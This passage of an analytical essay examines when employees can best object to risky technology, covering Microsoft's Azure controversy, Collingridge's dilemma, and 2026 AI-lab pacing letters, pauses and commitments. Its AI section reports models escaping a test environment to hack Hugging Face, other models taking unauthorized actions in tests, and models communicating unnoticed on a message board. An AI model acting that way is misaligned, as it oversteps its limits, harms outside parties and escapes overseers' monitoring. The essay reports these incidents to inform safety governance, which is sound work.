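Headquarters may itself have lacked information about how the ministry used Azure. In May 2026 the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary left after an investigation into whether its managers had been open about that use, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. If the managers had not been open, employees who took their concerns to headquarters were asking people who didn't have the information they needed to respond. Microsoft's own human rights checks did not find the misuse, as noted in a shareholder proposal published by IPJC (2026), a Catholic social justice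 group.

Microsoft has since promised stricter reviews before it signs contracts related to national security, and has created a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. Like the protest over Project Maven, the late objection at Microsoft may have made it easier for employees to object early.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people who want to control a technology face a dilemma. While it is new, they can change it easily but can't foresee its harmful effects well enough to justify the change. By the time the harm is clear, other products, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early British commission on motor cars, which thought the cars' most serious problem was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

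Early and late objections both have drawbacks under the dilemma, so it does not by itself favour waiting. Waiting is better only if the evidence gained is worth more than the control lost. Suppose insiders have doubts about 100 projects, of which 30 will prove harmful and 70 useful, and nobody can yet tell which. If they object to all of them early, they stop half. If they wait until the harm is visible, they object only to the 30 harmful projects, but by then they can stop only nine of them (30%).

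| | Harmful projects stopped | Useful projects stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Object early to all 100 | 15 | 35 |
| Wait for evidence | 9 | 0 |

Early objections succeed more often in this example, as the claim predicts, but waiting may still be better. Objecting early stops six more harmful projects but also 35 useful ones, so it is worthwhile only if a harmful project does at least about six times as much damage as a useful one does good.

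The answer depends on how much of the damage happens before anyone has evidence. If half the damage happens by then, late objections prevent only half as much, and the threshold falls to a little over three times. If all of it happens at once, as when an airliner crashes, objecting after the harm prevents none of it, and the threshold falls to about two and a third.

### Getting evidence earlier

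Collingridge's dilemma is less severe when someone can get evidence before the harm occurs. Thiokol could have run its simple test of cold rubber rings before the shuttle first flew, and simulator testing at Boeing revealed a problem with the 737 MAX's software more than four years before certification. An early objector can therefore ask the organization to run a test instead of canceling the project, although a test achieves little if its result doesn't reach people who will act on it, as Boeing's case shows.

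For some projects, such as the hydrogen bomb, getting the evidence means carrying out much of the project. Some harms appear only after millions of people have adopted a product, or depend on what a customer does in secret. No laboratory test would have shown Microsoft what Unit 8200 intended to store. Commissioned evidence is better at revealing technical faults than misuse.

### Keeping the decision reversible

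Collingridge's own remedy was to make decisions that are easy to correct instead of relying on forecasts. He preferred technologies whose faults show up quickly and cost little to fix, and he warned against large projects with long construction times that leave no alternative. An objector who follows this advice only has to show that the organization could be wrong and would then be unable to change course, without proving that the project will do harm.

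That could mean asking for a short contract, a break clause or a right to suspend service. Lawfare calls technology companies' power to cut off a government's surveillance a "kill switch", which the maker of an aircraft or a bomb does not have after delivery. Microsoft's standard terms let it withdraw services from Unit 8200, whereas the Project Nimbus contract barred Google and Amazon from doing the same. But Microsoft had lost the competition for Nimbus, so it also had less Israeli business to protect.

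One drawback of flexibility is that customers may avoid a supplier that can leave. Globes reported estimates that Israeli defence units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google by May 2026. The defence ministry's contract with Microsoft was due for renewal at the end of the year, reportedly on a smaller scale. Reversible decisions also offer little protection against irreversible harm, such as the escape of a deadly germ.

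### Whether early warnings use up credibility

If someone objects early and often, colleagues may have stopped listening by the time there is evidence. Suppose a manager thinks a colleague is equally likely to be careful, with warnings that prove right half the time, or an alarmist, whose warnings prove right one time in ten. The manager should give the first warning a 30% chance of being right. After three false alarms, the chance that the colleague is careful falls to about 15%, and the chance that a fourth warning is right falls to about 16%. That could still justify a delay if lives are at stake, but a busy manager may dismiss the warning without doing the calculation.

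There is little direct evidence on whether false alarms make employees less credible. The experiments on the deaf effect found that credibility matters, but they did not test whether earlier false alarms had reduced it. Research on weather warnings is more relevant. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with a higher rate of false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), people decided whether to treat roads against ice with advice from a computer. Frequent false alarms made their decisions worse, but a slight reduction in false alarms made no reliable difference. Telling people the probability of freezing improved their decisions.

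These studies concern repeated public forecasts, and a colleague who objects to two or three projects in a career may lose much less trust. Still, the finding about probabilities suggests that an early objector should put a number on the risk. A person who warns of a one in ten chance of disaster hasn't been proved wrong when nothing happens. An objector who also writes down the forecast and the result that would confirm it may even gain credibility if that result appears.

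## AI developers: when they commit and when staff have objected

AI developers usually get their first hard evidence about a new model after they have already made several commitments. Staff can't test a model until the company has trained it, and training requires computers that the company arranged to buy or rent long before. Anyone who objects before those tests has to rely on forecasts and on how the previous model behaved.

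### What binds the company and what binds one model

The largest commitments aren't tied to any particular model. In a securities filing on 2 November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Fortune, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), put its third-quarter revenue at $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. If the payments were spread evenly over ten years, for illustration, Anthropic would owe about $90 billion a year and take in $68 billion. It therefore has to grow, raise money or get out of some contracts, whether or not its next model is on time.

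These contracts put less pressure on the company to release any single model on time than you might expect from their size. Computers booked for training can also serve existing customers or run safety experiments, so the company can delay one model without wasting them. A lasting slowdown in the company's growth would be much harder to afford.

A public share offering also commits the whole company, because investors buy shares expecting growth. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Eleven days later the company announced it had delayed training its next model, and its shares rose 15.9% that day. Other news may have moved the price, but investors did not obviously react badly to the delay.

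OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has put off the commitment of going public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out an offering in 2026 because of the work needed on safety and on cooperation with governments (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

A training run commits the developer to one model. It begins with pretraining, a long stage in which the model learns from huge amounts of data. A company that halts a run can usually resume from a saved copy, so a pause mainly delays the work, but abandoning the run wastes the computing already used.

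A developer's staff sometimes start using a finished model long before the public can. This internal use is easy to overlook as a commitment point because nobody signs anything, but researchers come to depend on the model and use it to build the next one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ABC News, METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the increase.

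| Commitment | What it binds | Likely cost of delaying one model |
|---|---|---|
| Computing contracts and data centres | The company, to continued growth | Small, if the computers have other uses |
| Public share offering | The company, to investors' expectations | Perhaps a lower share price |
| Training run | One model | Time |
| Internal use | One model, then those built with its help | Slower research |
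| Promises to customers | One model or a continuing service | Penalties or lost business |
| Release date | One model | Some reputation, and a head start for rivals |

### A rushed test and a request to speak freely

The best-known dispute over a release date concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the date in advance, and that some safety staff felt pressured to fit tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. No catastrophe followed, but a week of testing just before a fixed date leaves little time to act on a bad result.

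In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter known as the "right to warn" letter. Six of them withheld their names. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns except to the companies that might be failing to address them. The Hill reports that they asked developers not to enter into agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to support "a culture of open criticism". The letter was about whether staff could safely object at all, and it did not ask anyone to stop or delay a model.

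Staff have also objected while their employers were negotiating with customers. In early 2026, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", calling for resistance to US military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies later accepted military contracts. Google accepted its contract in April, on the same day it received another staff letter.

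### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two models it was testing had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About a week later, on 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

They wrote that developers believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems. They said society might need to buy time, but competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

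The signers wanted the option to pause or slow down in case the world needed it later. They did not ask anyone to do so yet, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Some headlines made this sound like a demand to slow down at once, including ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) and Euronews' *The people building AI* (2026).

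The modest request probably attracted more signatures. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could sign even if they thought a slowdown would be premature. Dean Ball, one of the signers from OpenAI, wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the signers were playing down the danger. If experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately.

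By the first evening, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, according to a count quoted by Mowshowitz that used staff numbers from LinkedIn. Many senior people signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reports that 267 of the first 1,134 signers (24%) were anonymous. The figure for the 2024 letter was 46%, but signing by name was presumably safer for employees when their company's leaders had signed too.

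Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is therefore weak evidence that managers listen to objections. It was not strictly an insider objection, because its signers asked a government for help and did not ask their employers to give up anything. A company could therefore support it and carry on training as planned.

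### What happened after the letter

On 4 August the White House met the main AI companies, which agreed to a voluntary framework for the government to review their most advanced models. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it. President Trump had ordered officials to create the framework in June, before the letter, so the letter did not prompt it. The framework also covers reviews of individual models, whereas the signers had asked for a way to pace the whole field internationally.

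Both companies that endorsed the letter slowed some of their work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. Kahn (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks. On 28 August, ten days after those reports, OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model.

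Anthropic's models had also accessed real computer systems without authorization during tests. On 1 September the company disclosed that it had paused training in some environments while it added live monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes, the closed systems where it tests models. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

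Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, writes that the companies took these steps partly in response to staff concerns, including the July letter. The incidents are a more obvious explanation, since the companies used the pauses to investigate them and fix the weaknesses they revealed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading developers, not just case-by-case decisions.

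On 3 September, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws also called on developers to immediately negotiate a joint pacing framework with outside verification. They did not see this as a replacement for government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*).

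A few days later Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned publicly. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the dangers but were racing because they trusted themselves more than their rivals. Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with much of this. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

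On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that developers needed to slow down. Within nine hours Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it. Huamani and Chan (2026) note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that this agreement followed the resignation.

The resignation may have hastened the essay, but it probably was not the only cause. Anthropic had already promised on 1 September to say more about pacing "in the coming weeks". Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, adds that congressional elections were 51 days away and that legislators had begun to think cracking down on AI could win them votes. Companies that expected new rules had a reason to propose their own first.

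The clearest action came in November, when Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). More than 100 technical staff moved from building more capable models to safety and security projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

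*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had prompted the delay. If so, the delay differs from the summer's pauses, because the company acted before the training run and without a new failure to investigate. It is the best recent evidence that a developer with enormous spending commitments can still delay a model. It is weaker evidence about staff influence, because the chief executive himself favoured slowing down and no specific employee request is known to have led to the decision.

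The main thing the signers wanted still doesn't exist. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. But the two companies agree only on measuring AI progress, not on where the limit should be, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026).

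### Promises to pause

A conditional pause commitment is a developer's advance promise to halt if a stated danger appears or a stated safeguard is missing. Anthropic made one in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, when it promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the safety measures they required. By September 2026 it had removed its pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

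In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development of any model that reached "Critical", its highest danger level, until it had specified suitable safeguards. That version also introduced an exception, under which OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. The exception would apply when competition was strongest, which is also when staff would most need OpenAI to keep its promise.

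Amodei made looser promises in his November 2026 essay. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also said the company would extend the six-week delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. In both cases, Anthropic decides whether the condition has been met. An employee who thinks it has been met would have to win an argument about what the company believes, which is harder than pointing to a failed test.

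He also proposed a stronger version, in which the law would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. A developer could not drop such a rule when it became inconvenient, the way Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. Staff could also take their concerns to evaluators whose careers did not depend on the company.

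### Six moments to press

The people deciding, the available evidence and the remaining choices all change as a model moves towards release.

| Moment | What remains open | Evidence | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a computing contract | How much the company must grow | Forecasts | Chief executive and board |
| Before training | Whether, when and how securely to train | The previous model's behaviour and security reviews | Chief executive and research leaders |
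| At an agreed danger threshold | Whether to keep the promise to halt | A test result | The developer, unless the law gives others a say |
| Before internal use | Who may use the model, and for what | First tests of the finished model | Research and security leaders |
| Before release | The date and the public's safeguards | The fullest tests | Chief executive, with government influence |
| After an incident | Whether to resume, and with what changes | A real failure | Chief executive, under outside pressure |

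Before a company signs a computing contract, nobody can say much about the model that will eventually use the computers, but staff could still object to the terms. They could ask for a right to postpone deliveries or resell unused capacity, which might cost the company little during negotiations and make a later pause much cheaper. However, few employees see these contracts beforehand, as with Google's military deals. The signers of the July letter worried about competitive pressure but did not mention the contracts that add to it.

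An objector has more evidence just before training, because the previous model has been in use for months and the company knows whether its security has kept up. Staff can ask for specific improvements before the run starts, which is roughly what Anthropic chose to do in November. But the new model may behave differently from the old one, and if the old one has a clean record, a request for delay might look unnecessary.

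Like the targets that can limit escalation, a danger threshold helps only if the company agreed to it earlier and still accepts it. Even then, managers may dispute the test result or decide that new safeguards are good enough. A useful threshold should therefore specify the test, who will judge the result and what must stop.

Staff can first study the finished model itself at the internal-use stage. Anthropic plans to experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable successors (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei presented the wait as a small step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

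The 14-day wait before using a new model would slow research only slightly. Suppose a laboratory trains a new model every 90 days, and completes 2 units of research a day with its old model and 2.5 with the new one. It would complete 225 units in 90 days without the wait. Working at the old rate for the first 14 days and the new rate for the other 76 would reduce that to 218, or about 3% less. The main benefit is two weeks to find problems, and how much that helps depends on whether anyone can extend the wait after finding one.

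By the time of release, the company has its best test results, but customers and the public may already expect a date. US officials also intervened at this stage in the summer of 2026, when they had Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). A company can still withdraw a model after release if it runs on the company's own computers, as Anthropic did, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

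After an incident, managers can no longer dismiss the danger as hypothetical, and the pauses of summer 2026 show that they may act within weeks. But they are likely to focus on the fault that caused the incident. OpenAI's pause ended after two weeks, and the company was soon training something more powerful. Managers also can't respond to an incident until someone notices it. According to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had trained models for months while the models shared what amounted to a message board, and it discovered this only after the attack on Hugging Face. Collingridge's dilemma is especially severe here because the first visible failure could be irreversible.

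### If rivals carry on

The most common reply to a request for a pause is that competitors would overtake whoever paused. Fear of a rival helped defeat the 1949 advice against building the hydrogen bomb, and Amodei accepts a version of the argument. He wrote in September that democracies could slow down only by the amount their companies were ahead of Chinese ones, because otherwise Chinese projects would take the lead.

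That argument limits how long a pause can last but doesn't rule one out. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay would use up about 12% to 23% of that lead. American companies are much closer to each other. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American rival, it would lose almost half of that lead in six weeks. A joint pause by all the American developers would leave their order unchanged, so they could pause for longer together than any of them could alone. A lost lead is also hard to rebuild, so a second pause would start from a smaller one.

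Anthropic had an early version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but unilaterally chose not to release it, partly to avoid setting off a race. According to NDTV, Amodei later said that "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic probably lost the lead in consumer AI as a result. His account flatters the company, and nobody can check what would have happened otherwise. If it is accurate, it supports both sides, because the restraint gained some time but a rival then released its own product anyway.

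Rivals sometimes respond when one developer acts first. Three competitors publicly supported Amodei's September essay within hours, which they might not have done if he had waited for them to go first. But public support requires little of a company. David Sacks, a former Trump official who thinks that slowing down would help China, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Anthropic's delay partly met that challenge.

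Staff can make their request easier to accept by making it depend on what rival companies do. An employee might ask for a short pause now and a longer one if two named rivals agree to do the same, with outsiders checking that all the companies comply. One obstacle is that companies can break competition law by agreeing to restrict their output. An OpenAI employee who signed the July letter raised this problem, and Anthropic has asked for a mechanism that is "lawful" as well as verifiable.

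### If staff can be replaced

A single resignation may change little inside a company. When Coxon left, Anthropic lost a researcher who might have objected to the next training run. If the most worried people keep leaving, those who remain will tend to be more comfortable with the risks.

Employees have more influence as a group, especially where they are hard to recruit. In his November essay, quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says that when candidates accept a job because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has a reason to present Anthropic as a good influence, but the mechanism is plausible, and staff at any developer could use it. Mowshowitz warns that candidates may name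 a practice just to please a prospective employer.

The mix of signers in July suggests that this influence comes from being hard to replace. Anthropic could probably have replaced most of the 546 employees who signed on the first day if they had left one at a time, but not a tenth of its staff at once, and certainly not its co-founders. None of the signers threatened to leave, however, so the letter does not show what such a threat would achieve.

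This influence may not last. If AI systems take over more of the research, as the signers expect, a company will need fewer people to keep going after a walkout. Objectors who wait for better evidence may by then have a stronger case but less power to press it. That is a reason to agree on safeguards while developers still depend on their staff, even if it is too early to ask for a pause.

### If only the release is delayed

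Delaying a release protects the public from some dangers, such as criminals using the model to break into computers, but not from dangers that arise inside the company. OpenAI was still testing the models that attacked Hugging Face, so a later release date would not have prevented the attack. Researchers can also keep using a delayed model to help build its successor, and the public may know less about it than about a model that outsiders can try.

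A long delay could even widen the gap between what a developer can do and what governments and rival companies know about. The July letter's signers worried mainly about automated research, which happens before release. Stopping it would require limits on training or internal use, and Anthropic's two-week wait is only an experiment so far.

An employee who can win only a later release date should therefore also ask the company to take precautions in the meantime, such as keeping the model off the internet, not using it to train the next model, or letting outside evaluators examine it. These precautions need not affect any product that customers already use, and a company that has told the public the model isn't ready would find it awkward to argue that its own researchers can use it without limits.
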